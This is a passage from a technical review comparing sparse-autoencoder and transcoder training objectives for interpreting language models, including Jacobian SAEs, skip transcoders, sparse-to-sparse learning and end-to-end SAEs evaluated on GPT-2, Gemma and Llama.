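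The results were better on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks were simple, with two hidden layers of 60 neurons and an accuracy of about 47%. The new basis needed fewer edges than principal components in every layer and every seed. It also isolated a single direction in each layer that distinguishes animals from vehicles, while principal components spread the distinction over several directions. On its own, the direction in the final layer separated the two groups almost as well as the whole network did, with an AUROC of 0.932 against 0.946. (AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random animal above a random vehicle, or the other way round for a vehicle score.)

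Whether an image shows an animal or a vehicle explained only 54% of the variation along this direction. To test whether the rest was noise or served some other purpose, Bushnaq and colleagues set each image's value along the direction to the average for its correct group, which erased the remaining variation. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some of this gain was inevitable, since the intervention gives the network information about the correct group, but accuracy would probably have fallen if the erased variation had been important for classification.

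On GPT2-small the method brought no real gain. Its first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but so did the first four principal components, and most other directions were hard to interpret in either basis. One direction responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but this did not explain the text that activated it moderately. In both bases, Bushnaq and colleagues could delete 80 to 95% of the edges before cross-entropy rose by 0.1. The new basis did slightly better, but the results were noisy. It was more consistently sparse on TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on children's stories. Bushnaq and colleagues judged that even a similar gain on GPT2-small would not enable new kinds of analysis.

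They suspect that language models represent more features than they have dimensions, in which case no rotation can give every feature its own coordinate. This explanation fits the later success of SAEs, but the experiment does not test it. The negative result is therefore weak evidence about next-layer objectives in general, because the method also uses a basis that may be too small.

### The comparison with a global version

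Bushnaq and colleagues also tried a global version, which replaces the Jacobian to the next layer with the Jacobian to the final layer. On one seed of the modular addition model, the global version needed 131 edges across the attention layer and 82 across the MLP, compared with 133 and 82 for the local version. The features were very similar, and neither graph was clearly easier to interpret. They report similar results on TinyStories-1M and kept the local version because it took less compute.

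This is a direct comparison of a local and a global objective, but the two are more alike than their names suggest. Let $A$ be the Jacobian from one layer to the next and $K$ the Jacobian from there to the final layer, both in whitened coordinates. The two versions then compute

$$M_{\text{local}} = \mathbb{E}\big[A^\top\, \mathbb{E}[K^\top K]\, A\big], \qquad M_{\text{global}} = \mathbb{E}\big[A^\top K^\top K A\big]$$

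for a layer two steps from the end. (Further back, the local version takes another average at each step.) If $K$ is the same for every input, as in a linear network, the two matrices are equal. They differ only when an input that changes $A$ also tends to change $K$.

Suppose that on half the inputs the next layer passes a direction on but the final layer doesn't use it, and on the other half the next layer blocks it but the final layer would have used it. The direction never affects the output, so its global score is zero. The local version averages each step separately and multiplies the averages, which gives the direction a score of $\frac12 \times \frac12 = \frac14$.

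Such differences had little room to show up in these small models. The graph of the modular addition model has four layers of features, and the two versions are identical by definition at the last two. Bushnaq and colleagues did not run the comparison on GPT2-small, where the averaging could matter more, and they give edge counts for only one seed. The result suggests that, in a shallow network, passing information about the output back one layer at a time can substitute well for computing the full Jacobian. It does not show that a plain next-layer objective, with no information from the output, would do as well. It is also weak evidence about end-to-end training of SAEs, since both versions rely on derivatives and neither puts a reconstruction into the network during fitting.

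### Jacobian SAEs

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, use a dictionary larger than the layer, which avoids the limit on the number of features. They train two TopK SAEs at once, one on an MLP's input $x$ and the other on its output $y$. To find how the two sets of features are connected, they turn the input features back into an activation, run it through the real MLP and encode the result with the output SAE. If $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of output feature $i$ with respect to input feature $j$, the loss is

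$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x,\hat x) + \text{MSE}(y,\hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\lvert J_{ij}\rvert$$

The last term pushes most derivatives toward zero, so each output feature depends on only a few input features. Without it, the two SAEs would train independently, and each output feature might depend a little on every active input feature.

Computing $J$ in full would be impractical. With 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, it has about a trillion entries. But a TopK SAE has only $k$ active features per token, and a small change to an inactive feature has no effect because the TopK step sets it back to zero. At most $k^2$ entries per token are therefore nonzero, or 1,024 for $k=32$. Farnik and colleagues also derived a formula for these entries that takes three matrix multiplications instead of $k$ backward passes. On Pythia-70M, training a pair of SAEs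 with the Jacobian penalty took 72 minutes, about 9% longer than the 66 minutes that two ordinary SAEs would take at 33 minutes each.

The penalty reduces accuracy somewhat. On Pythia-410M, Farnik and colleagues found a good compromise at $\lambda = 0.5$, where the Jacobian was far sparser than with ordinary SAEs and the model's cross-entropy was only slightly worse. Automated interpretability scores were about the same. In another of their models, every measure of quality worsened once $\lambda$ went above 1. Nearly all of the decline was in the output SAE, and they do not establish why.

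A control experiment compared trained networks with randomly weighted ones. Jacobians were sparser in the trained networks, and the penalty increased sparsity much more in those networks. So the method seems to pick up structure that the model learned in training, as well as structure that the penalty would impose on any MLP.

A large change to an input feature can have a large effect even when the derivative is small, so Farnik and colleagues also subtracted 1 from input features, whose median strength was 2.5. For 97.7% of feature pairs, the output feature changed by almost exactly the amount the derivative predicted. This reduces the concern for MLPs, but the penalty makes most derivatives tiny, so many of these matches may be between two numbers close to zero.

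The Local Interaction Basis uses derivatives to remove directions that do not affect the next layer. Jacobian SAEs instead penalise nonzero derivatives. A feature that does not affect the MLP's output has derivatives of zero and incurs no penalty, but training still favours reconstructing it because of the MSE term. The method can therefore produce a cleaner map of the connections without showing which of them matter.

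Farnik and colleagues applied the penalty to one MLP at a time. *SCALAR* (2025) extends the calculation to an MLP and the skip connection around it, so that the output is $x + \text{MLP}(x)$ (with a normalisation step inside the MLP term). The Jacobian is then the sum of a term for the direct path and a term for the path through the MLP. This is closer to the residual stream, where much of each layer's activation is copied from the previous layer.

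*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies a related penalty to crosscoders, which reconstruct the activations of several layers from one shared set of features. The penalty discourages features from interacting inside an MLP's neurons. In a 33-million-parameter story model, ablating the dominant feature at the neurons already reduced performance three times as much as ablating the next largest when the crosscoder had no penalty. With the penalty, keeping only the dominant feature preserved a significant share of the model's performance.

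### Transcoders against known features

Transcoders also link two places in the network, since they predict an MLP's output from its input. This could make their features closer to the MLP's real computation than an SAE's features are, but nobody knows what the right features are in an ordinary model.

*Sparse Transformer* avoids this with a language model whose MLP outputs are sums of known vectors. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active on a token contribute to the output. The neurons are also much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model with about the same loss. They scored 0.866 in an automated test where guessing scores 0.5, while the ordinary model's neurons scored 0.605.

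With eight active features in each tool, the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and its closest match was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also had about a quarter of the SAE's reconstruction error, even though its task looks harder.

This test favours the transcoder in one way, because the MLP has the same form as a transcoder. To check whether that explains the result, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, who built the model, changed the number of active features and the rule for choosing them. The transcoder still did better every time. But every variant kept a single wide layer of sparse units, so the advantage may not hold for an MLP built differently.

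The transcoder's reconstruction left only about 1% of the variance unexplained, but its features were still some way from the true ones, even though it could have represented the MLP exactly. A transcoder can therefore have very low local error and still give a partly wrong account of the computation, even when a perfect account is available.

### Skip transcoders on ordinary models

In ordinary language models, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared SAEs with transcoders and with a new variant, the skip transcoder:

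$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1x+b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

With $k$ active features, an ordinary transcoder can respond to small changes in its input along at most $k$ directions, while an MLP usually responds along many more. The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ models the roughly linear part of the MLP's behaviour, so the features can be reserved for the rest. Paulo and colleagues trained all three tools on squared error at the MLP's output, then measured how much the model's cross-entropy rose when each tool's output replaced the MLP's.

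| Model | Active features | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Both kinds of transcoder had features that were easier to interpret than the SAE's. In one test, a language model reads a description of a feature and judges whether highlighted words fit it. On Pythia-160M with 32 active features, the judging model's accuracy was 74.6% for the SAE, 85.4% for the transcoder and 86.4% for the skip transcoder.

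In the table, however, the ordinary transcoder preserved the model's predictions less well than the SAE. It also did worse with 64 active features than with 32, even though more features should make the task easier, so some of these differences may be noise from training. The skip transcoder did best throughout, but some of its computation passes through a dense matrix, and someone who reads only the features would miss that part.

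### Transcoder features that copy neurons

A transcoder could also do well by copying the MLP's own neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many do. They examined 13 open-source transcoders and called a feature a *neuron feature* if the directions it reads from and writes to both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron features made up 6 to 37% of the dictionary but 58 to 83% of all feature activations. They were much rarer in early layers.

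The other features had a weaker connection to the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobian of a transcoder with that of the MLP it replaces, using a similarity score that is 1 for a perfect match. The full transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored the same, and the other features together scored about 0.05. Non-neuron features also varied more between training runs. When two transcoders with a million features each differed only in their random seed, just 22,000 features had a close match in the other run, and nearly half of those were neuron features.

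In one kind of transcoder, many non-neuron features had barely moved from their random starting values, but this did not happen in another kind trained with a different activation function. Some of the instability may therefore come from the training method. A match with a neuron doesn't by itself show that a feature is a natural unit of the computation, because an MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, and copying the neurons is an easy way to predict it.

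*Sparse Transformer* illustrates this concern with an experiment that trained a small dense MLP to imitate one of the paper's sparse layers. Each dense neuron ended up combining about 150 of the sparse ones. If ordinary MLPs are like this, a feature that copies a neuron copies a similar mixture. Shabalin and Piotrowski found support for both views. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when judged only by their strongest activations, but harder when weaker activations were included. Transcoders also represented some specific things that neurons did not. For 75.6% of a set of two-word phrases, the selected transcoder feature fired on the phrase in its strongest example, while the neurons almost never did.

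Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons for each token and passed the result through a trained linear map. On Gemma 3 4B, this gave a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, although it reconstructed the MLP's output much less accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. This is plausible given the theory in the previous section, but they trained the linear map partly on KL divergence, and without it the pruned neurons did badly on both measures. Some of the advantage may therefore come from training on the output rather than from the neurons.

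### Sparse-to-sparse learning

In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) combine a next-layer objective with an output loss at the end of the model. For each layer, they train an encoder that turns the residual stream $h_t$ into a sparse code $z_t$, and a decoder that predicts the next layer's residual stream $\hat h_{t+1}$ from that code.

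Training has two phases. In the first, each layer learns to predict the next activation with 64 active features, using squared error, except that the last layer minimises KL divergence on the model's output. In the second phase only 32 features may be active, and training proceeds backwards from the last layer, which again minimises KL divergence. Each earlier layer then learns to predict the features of the layer after it. Its prediction goes through the next layer's encoder, which stays frozen, and the loss compares the resulting code with the real one:

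$$\hat z_{t+1} = \text{TopK}\big(\text{Enc}_{t+1}(\hat h_{t+1})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_t = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\rVert_2^2$$

The last layer learns features that are useful for the output, the layer before it learns features that predict those, and so on. Like the Local Interaction Basis, the method passes information about the output backwards one layer at a time. It does not send gradients through the language model's own layers, which keeps the compute low. On GPT-2 Large, training took 3.2 hours, compared with 2.1 for ordinary SAEs and 8.4 for end-to-end SAEs.

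Kaneko and colleagues tested eight models with up to about 2 billion parameters. When they replaced the activations at one layer at a time, the average KL divergence was 0.048 for sparse-to-sparse learning, 0.052 for end-to-end SAEs, 0.077 for transcoders and 0.089 for ordinary SAEs. Sparse-to-sparse learning surprisingly beat end-to-end SAEs, which train directly on KL divergence and have the easier task of reconstructing an activation they receive instead of predicting it from the previous layer. The end-to-end SAEs had probably not reached the best solution available to them, since they made only one pass over the training text and sparse-to-sparse learning made two. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that sparse-to-sparse learning, which needs less compute, is competitive in practice than that its objective is better.

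A control experiment on GPT-2 Large is more informative about the objective. Kaneko and colleagues started both versions from the same first phase and trained them for the same number of further steps. One version predicted the next layer's features, while the other went on predicting that layer's full activation. The version that predicted features left slightly more of the activation's variance unexplained (14.2% against 13.7%), but it preserved the model's output better, with a KL divergence of 0.046 against 0.068.

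Features in neighbouring layers also matched better. Kaneko and colleagues paired 50 features with their strongest successors in the next layer, used one language model to describe each feature and used another to check whether the two descriptions referred to the same concept. By this test, 72% of pairs matched with sparse-to-sparse learning and 48% with end-to-end SAEs. They call this result preliminary, and sparse-to-sparse training directly rewards such links. Features that persist across layers make a model easier to follow, but the model may not process concepts so neatly.

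### What the next layer can and cannot tell us

An objective that links a layer to the next one gives more information than reconstruction about which parts of an activation the network uses and how it uses them. This helped the Local Interaction Basis leave out unused directions in small networks and helped transcoders recover more of the known neurons in the sparse model. The benefit depends on how a method uses the link. Jacobian SAEs, for example, simplify connections without selecting the important ones.

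A direction can have a large effect on the next layer and no effect on the output. The residual stream makes this problem worse because it copies almost every direction forward to the next layer, so a plain next-layer score is weak evidence of whether a direction matters to the output. Transcoders and Jacobian SAEs avoid the copying by covering only the MLP, but the MLP's output goes back into the residual stream, where later layers may or may not use it.

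Passing information back from the output is meant to solve this, and Kaneko and colleagues came close to isolating its effect in one experiment. They repeated the second phase of training from the first layer to the last instead of from the last to the first, so most layers learned to predict features that had not yet been adjusted to the output. They then used the features to make generated text more positive or negative, and let every version change the model's output distribution by the same amount. Forward training did worse than backward training on all eight models. On GPT-2 Large, the average shift in the probability of positive sentiment was 0.174 with forward training and 0.197 with backward training. This modest difference suggests that much of the method's benefit on this task comes from the link between neighbouring layers and a smaller part from the output loss.

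Even the backward version gives only indirect information about the output. Its loss weights errors in the next layer's features equally, whether a feature affects the prediction a lot or a little. If the next layer's 32 active features leave something out, the loss does not train earlier layers to preserve it, even if the original model uses it many layers later.

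## Matched training runs on a single layer

Training the same SAE on the same layer with different losses can show what an end-to-end loss changes. Braun and colleagues did this with GPT2-small in 2024, and several later papers start from their comparison.

### The three losses

Braun and colleagues trained a local SAE, an end-to-end SAE and a combined SAE, which adds the later-layer penalty from the first section to the end-to-end loss. In full, the combined loss is

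$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi\,\lVert h\rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{N-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{N-1}\lVert \hat a_k - a_k\rVert_2^2$$

Here $l$ is the SAE's layer, $N$ is the number of layers, and $\phi$ sets the sparsity penalty. The weight $\beta$ is shared equally among the later layers. The sum starts one layer after the SAE, so the loss doesn't directly penalize errors at layer $l$. Braun and colleagues hoped this would let the SAE leave out whatever the rest of the network doesn't use.

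They placed the SAEs in the residual stream just before layers 2, 6 and 10, counting from zero. Each SAE started with 46,080 features, or 60 per dimension of the stream, and was trained on 400,000 samples of 1,024 tokens of web text. They repeated the training with a range of sparsity penalties to trace a curve for each loss.

The model, the data and the SAE's architecture were the same throughout, so a consistent gap between the curves should come from the loss. Braun and colleagues chose their architecture and training details to get the best results from the local SAE, then reused them for the other two, so the comparison did not favor their own method. But they inserted only one SAE at a time, so the runs can't show how errors from several SAEs combine.

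In experiments on artificial data, Deshpande matched the competing SAEs more strictly, giving them the same starting weights, batches and stopping rule. Unlike Braun and colleagues, Deshpande also included a control that used scrambled information about the task, which helps separate the effect of the right information from the effect of simply having an extra term in the loss.

### Sparsity and cross-entropy

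For a detailed comparison, Braun and colleagues picked SAEs with similar cross-entropy increases:

| Layer | SAE | Active features per token | Live features | Cross-entropy increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | Combined | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
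| 6 | Combined | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | Combined | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

At layer 6, the end-to-end SAE needed about 40% as many active features as the local one. The combined SAE needed slightly more than half as many, but it also preserved the model's predictions better. At layer 10, the runs are less closely matched, and the comparison makes the combined SAE look better than it is because its cross-entropy increase was 0.022 higher than the local SAE's.

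At layer 6, both output-trained SAEs increased cross-entropy by less than 45% as much as a local SAE of equal sparsity, for any L0 between 50 and 300. The advantage looks smaller at layer 10, where SAEs with 62 to 75 active features had increases of 0.131 (end-to-end), 0.144 (combined) and 0.202 (local). Giving the local SAEs a larger dictionary or twice as much data did not noticeably close the gap at layer 6.

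Braun, Taylor and colleagues first reported these figures in a May 2024 preprint. They repeated the claims at the start of the version published at NeurIPS later that year, and still reported "fewer than half the active features" in their October slides. They also trained a few SAEs on TinyStories-1M, where the end-to-end SAE again beat the local one.

The result for live features is less clear. At similar cross-entropy, the end-to-end SAEs had fewer live features than the local SAEs in every layer. At similar L0, they had slightly more at layer 2 (20,000 against 18,000) and layer 6 (25,000 against 21,000), but preserved the model's predictions much better. Only the combined SAE had fewer than the local SAEs in both comparisons.

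Some of this may be a side effect of training speed. The three losses produce gradients of very different sizes. At layer 6, the average gradient was about 27 times as large for the combined SAE as for the local one. Braun and colleagues also found that raising the learning rate could lower the number of live features in any of the three SAEs. But gradient size can't be the whole explanation, because at layer 10 the combined SAE had smaller gradients than the local SAE and still had 8,000 fewer live features.

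### Activations after the SAE

The end-to-end SAE reproduced the model's output through different intermediate activations. Its reconstruction error at every later layer was much larger than the local SAE's, although both SAEs increased cross-entropy by almost the same amount.

Much of the error was in scale. At layer 6 the end-to-end SAE's reconstructions had, on average, 31% of the length of the original activations, and at layer 10 only 15%. (These figures exclude the first token of each text, where activations are unusually large.) The local SAE's reconstructions had 92% and 91%. GPT2-small normalises the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer, which largely undoes a change in overall scale. An SAE trained only on the output can therefore shrink its feature strengths with little effect on that output, and doing so lowers the loss because the sparsity penalty adds up those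 strengths.

The later layers still compute something different, however, because they add outputs of roughly the usual size to a shrunken stream, which changes the balance between old and new information. When Braun and colleagues normalised all activations before comparing them, the output-trained SAEs explained much more of the variance, but the overall pattern stayed the same, so the errors must have been partly in direction.

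The combined SAE produced almost the same error in later layers as the local SAE, with about half as many active features. It still reconstructed its own layer poorly. Its reconstructions had 56% of the original activations' length at layer 6 and 32% at layer 10, and they matched the activations' direction about as badly as the end-to-end SAE's did. Errors in a residual stream usually persist, so either the later layers corrected part of this error or other errors there became large enough to hide it.

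This shows that an SAE can keep later-layer activations close to the originals without making sparsity or cross-entropy much worse. It is weaker evidence that the features are the right ones, because later-layer error was part of the combined SAE's loss. Agreement between random seeds was not part of any loss, so it is more independent evidence.

### Agreement between random seeds

Braun and colleagues trained each kind of SAE twice, using a different seed each time to set the starting weights and choose the text. The scores hardly changed between seeds. The two local SAEs learned similar features, as did the two combined SAEs, but the two end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones, which suggests that many different sets of features can produce nearly the same output.

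The free directions described in the theory section suggest how this can happen. Suppose a feature's direction is $s + n$, where $s$ affects the output and $n$ doesn't. An end-to-end loss supplies no gradient from the output to correct $n$, so whatever the random starting point put there can remain. If $n$ is as long as $s$ and two seeds end up with unrelated versions of it, then

$$\cos(s+n,\ s+n') = \frac{s\cdot s}{\lVert s+n\rVert\,\lVert s+n'\rVert} = \frac12$$

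The two features have the same effect on the output, yet a similarity of one half would normally count as a poor match. The sparsity penalty discourages features from having a component along $n$, because a feature of fixed length with such a component needs a greater strength to have the same effect. In these runs the penalty was evidently too weak to make different seeds produce matching features.

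Both $n$ and shrinkage increase the later-layer penalty, because the residual stream carries them forward into the activations on which the penalty is computed. This one term can therefore improve both later-layer reconstruction and seed agreement without fully returning the SAE to the local solution. Most of the combined SAE's features resembled features in the local SAE, but a separate group pointed in very different directions.

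Later work shows that even local SAEs agree less than Braun and colleagues' result might suggest. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained local SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They also found that ReLU SAEs with a penalty on feature strengths, the kind Braun and colleagues used, were more stable than TopK SAEs. Stability also depends on dictionary size. In one family of SAEs in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features matched across seeds with a dictionary of 512, but only 54.5% did with a dictionary of 32,768 and twice as many active features. The local baseline in Braun and colleagues' 2024 comparison was therefore probably close to the best case for agreement between seeds.

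In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 local TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared across runs, counting a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. The average reappearance rate was about 75%, but most features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features fired less often and tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. Removing them raised the model's loss only a little, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for how rarely the unstable ones fire.

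The unstable features also fell into much the same region of activation space in every run, as if each SAE had learned different axes for that region. So in a local SAE, the features that change between seeds are mostly ones the output hardly depends on. Running the same test on an end-to-end SAE would be informative. An SAE trained on the output should contain few such features, so its instability may instead come from the unused part of features that do affect the output.

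### Feature splitting

A large local SAE often represents one concept with several narrow features that point in similar directions, which is called feature splitting. If the network treats those features alike, the extra detail improves reconstruction without explaining anything more about the network's behaviour.

As a rough measure of splitting, Braun and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. At layer 6, the average similarity was 0.166 higher in the local SAE than in the end-to-end SAE, and 0.04 higher than in the combined SAE. The local SAE's larger number of live features does not explain these differences, because within each kind of SAE the similarity tended to rise as the number of live features fell.

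They also drew a two-dimensional map that places similar features close together and inspected several regions where one kind of SAE had more features than the other. In one region, the combined SAE's features responded to "by" or "from" in many contexts, while the local SAE had separate features for phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "stop by". In another, the local SAE had 67 features and the combined SAE had 3. Most of the local SAE's features there predicted words that open a new sentence, with different features for technical prose and for baking recipes.

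In other regions, the combined SAE had more features than the local SAE. In one region, mostly concerned with the marker that separates documents, it had 48 features and the local SAE had 2. The network may distinguish several cases there, or the combined SAE may just split different things than the local SAE does. The map can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows the true features of GPT2-small.

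Olmo and colleagues later found some evidence that features crowd together in directions that affect the model's loss more. They sorted an end-to-end SAE's features by how close each was to its nearest neighbour and measured how sensitive the loss was to each feature's direction. The loss was about 54% more sensitive to the directions of the most crowded features than to those of the least crowded. In an ordinary TopK SAE, the difference was about 8%. High similarity between features may therefore reflect useful detail more often in an end-to-end SAE than in a local one, which makes it an uncertain measure of wasteful splitting.

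### Interpretability scores

An SAE could gain accuracy by using features that people cannot understand. To check for this, Braun and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write an explanation of each feature from the five examples that activated it most. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the explanation to predict the feature's activations on 20 other strongly activating examples. The researchers scored 198 to 201 randomly chosen features from each SAE this way.

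When they compared local and combined SAEs with similar L0, the average scores differed by no more than 0.03 at any layer, and none of the differences was significant (p = 0.61, 0.71 and 0.33 for layers 2, 6 and 10). When they matched cross-entropy increase instead, the combined SAE scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 (p ≈ 0.005) and 0.10 higher at layer 6 (p ≈ 0.0005). At layer 10 the difference was 0.02 (p = 0.41).

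The advantage at layer 6 seems to come from sparsity. Braun and colleagues compared one combined SAE, with 36.8 active features, with two local SAEs. The combined SAE scored 0.10 higher than the local SAE with 69.4 active features, but about the same as the one with 42.8. End-to-end training thus helps interpretability indirectly, by reaching a given level of performance with fewer active features. It does not seem to make features clearer at a given sparsity.

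The test used only examples that activate a feature strongly, so it gives little evidence about weaker activations, and Braun and colleagues reported the comparison for the combined SAE but not for the end-to-end one. Olmo and colleagues partly addressed this omission by having three human raters judge 384 features from layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of GPT2-small without knowing which kind of SAE each feature came from. The raters found end-to-end features slightly less interpretable than those of ordinary TopK SAEs.

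### A direction with little effect on the output

On the map for layer 10, one region contained 593 features from the local SAE and 2 from the combined SAE. The features had no common meaning, but they all pointed partly away from the first principal component of the activations, the direction along which activations vary most.

Much of that variation comes from the first token of each text, where the value along this direction is extremely large. The correlation between the original value and the combined SAE's reconstruction was 0.996 at the first token but only 0.262 at all other positions. The local SAE reconstructed the value accurately throughout.

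Braun and colleagues tested whether the combined SAE had lost anything that affects the model's output. At every position except the first, they replaced the value along this direction with the value from a different text. The model's output distribution changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01. The same replacement had a larger effect for every other direction among the first 30 principal components.

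This example shows that the problem in the theory section's two-coordinate model also occurs in a trained model. Braun and colleagues found the example by looking for a region where the two SAEs differed sharply, so we can't use it to estimate how much of a local SAE's dictionary is wasted this way.

### Gradient SAEs

The gradient SAE of Olmo and colleagues, which the theory section introduced, keeps the local loss but uses output gradients to help choose its active features. The score that decides which features stay active is

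$$\text{score}_i = z_i\,\big(1 + \mu\,\lvert d_i \cdot \nabla_a \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\rvert\big)$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's strength, $d_i$ is its direction, and $\nabla_a \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the gradient of the language model's cross-entropy with respect to the activation. The product of $z_i$ and the derivative along $d_i$ estimates how much the loss would change if the feature were absent. The chosen features keep their original strengths.

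Olmo and colleagues set $\mu$ to 100,000, which is reasonable because derivatives along feature directions are typically around 0.00002 to 0.00003. Suppose one feature has strength 3 and derivative 0.000005, and another has strength 2 and derivative 0.00004. Their scores are $3 \times 1.5 = 4.5$ and $2 \times 5 = 10$. With room for only one feature, an ordinary TopK SAE would keep the first because it is stronger, while the gradient SAE would keep the second because it matters more to the prediction.

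This also changes what the SAE learns, because only active features receive gradients during training. Features with little influence on the loss get fewer updates, and the SAE has to reconstruct the activation from influential ones.

On layer 7 of GPT2-small, the gradient SAE reconstructed activations about as well as a TopK SAE with the same sparsity. It raised the model's loss slightly less, mainly when many features were active, and this advantage also appeared in larger versions of GPT-2. With 32 active features, 34% of the gradient SAE's features were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for end-to-end training. Human raters found gradient SAE features about as interpretable as TopK features. When Olmo and colleagues added a gradient SAE feature's direction to the activation, the probability of the tokens associated with that feature rose on average more than five times as much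 as it did with TopK features.

These SAEs trained on only about 14 million tokens, roughly 3% of what Braun and colleagues used, so some of the differences could shrink with longer training. The gradient SAE also chooses features partly with hindsight, because the cross-entropy gradient depends on the token that actually came next, which the language model doesn't have when it makes its prediction. This could help the SAE preserve the parts of the activation that affect cross-entropy, which makes its lower loss somewhat weaker evidence for better features. Because the SAE needs this gradient, anyone who uses it must run the model forwards and backwards to find which features are active.

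*Beyond Input Activations* (2025) introduces GradSAE, a similarly named method that uses output gradients after training to find which of an existing SAE's features are influential. It doesn't retrain the SAE, so it can't recover anything the SAE never learned to represent.

### Larger models

Braun and colleagues studied GPT2-small, which was five years old at the time. Two papers from 2025 compared local and end-to-end SAEs on newer models with over a billion parameters.

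Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained local and end-to-end sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Each was a TopK SAE with 64 active features, trained on 2 billion tokens for Gemma or 4 billion for Llama. On Gemma, the end-to-end SAE brought the model's cross-entropy down to 2.57, while the local SAE never reached 2.59. On Llama, the end-to-end SAE reached 2.67, while the local SAE never reached 2.73.

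This supports the main result under a different sparsity rule. A TopK SAE has no penalty on feature strengths, so the end-to-end SAE could not have gained its advantage by shrinking them. Chen and colleagues may have underestimated that advantage, because they did not tune the learning rate for the end-to-end runs, which had apparently not converged after more than a week. End-to-end SAEs also did better than local ones in the smaller tests by Kaneko and colleagues, described in the previous section.

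Karvonen found that the advantage of end-to-end training depends on sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 features and 500 million training tokens, an SAE trained on MSE alone did as well as an end-to-end SAE or slightly better when 160 features were active. Braun and colleagues had found a large advantage at the same L0 on GPT2-small. Unlike Braun and colleagues, Karvonen included same-layer MSE in the end-to-end loss and used TopK SAEs, which usually reconstruct more accurately than ReLU SAEs with a strength penalty. Part of the gap on GPT2-small may therefore reflect a weaker local baseline, although Chen and colleagues' result suggests this is not the full explanation.

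Karvonen also saw signs of the freedom that troubled Braun and colleagues. Training an existing Gemma SAE further on KL divergence alone gave almost the same validation loss as training it on KL plus MSE, but significantly worse reconstruction error. Neither Karvonen nor Chen and colleagues used a later-layer penalty, so their comparisons don't show whether the combined SAE's better seed agreement holds in larger models.

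Good scores on cross-entropy or KL divergence are also not enough to show that an SAE's dictionary contains meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports on SAEs trained with some parts frozen at random values. They explained 12 to 13% less of the variance in the activations than fully trained SAEs, but matched them on both output metrics. This does not cancel the differences between objectives at equal sparsity, which are large on GPT2-small.

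End-to-end training does worse on tests based on known concepts. Karvonen used SAEBench, whose tests include deleting features to remove a misleading cue from a classifier and changing one fact about a city, such as its location, while leaving others intact. The end-to-end SAEs scored notably lower on several of these tests than SAEs with similar cross-entropy. They also did worse on feature absorption, where a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead.

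Karvonen suspects that the training data is part of the problem. End-to-end training needs whole passages in order, whereas people usually shuffle activations from many texts when they train a local SAE. But the MSE-trained SAEs in this comparison saw the same text in the same order, and Karvonen also found that larger batches, which mix more texts, made little difference to fine-tuning.

Another possibility is that the tests favour features that match human concepts, while the model's own computation is more entangled. An end-to-end SAE might then describe the model more faithfully and still score lower. This explanation is more plausible for the combined SAE, whose features recurred across seeds, than for SAEs trained on the output alone, whose features agreed poorly across seeds on GPT2-small.

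## Measured training cost and the effect of a short end-to-end fine-tune

End-to-end SAEs need fewer active features than local ones to preserve a model's predictions, but they take longer to train. Published estimates of the difference range from 2 times to 48 times, largely because they measure different things.

### Where the extra cost comes from

Training an SAE requires first running the language model on text to produce activations, a step Karvonen calls activation collection. With an end-to-end loss, updating the SAE takes about the same amount of compute, but collection takes much more.

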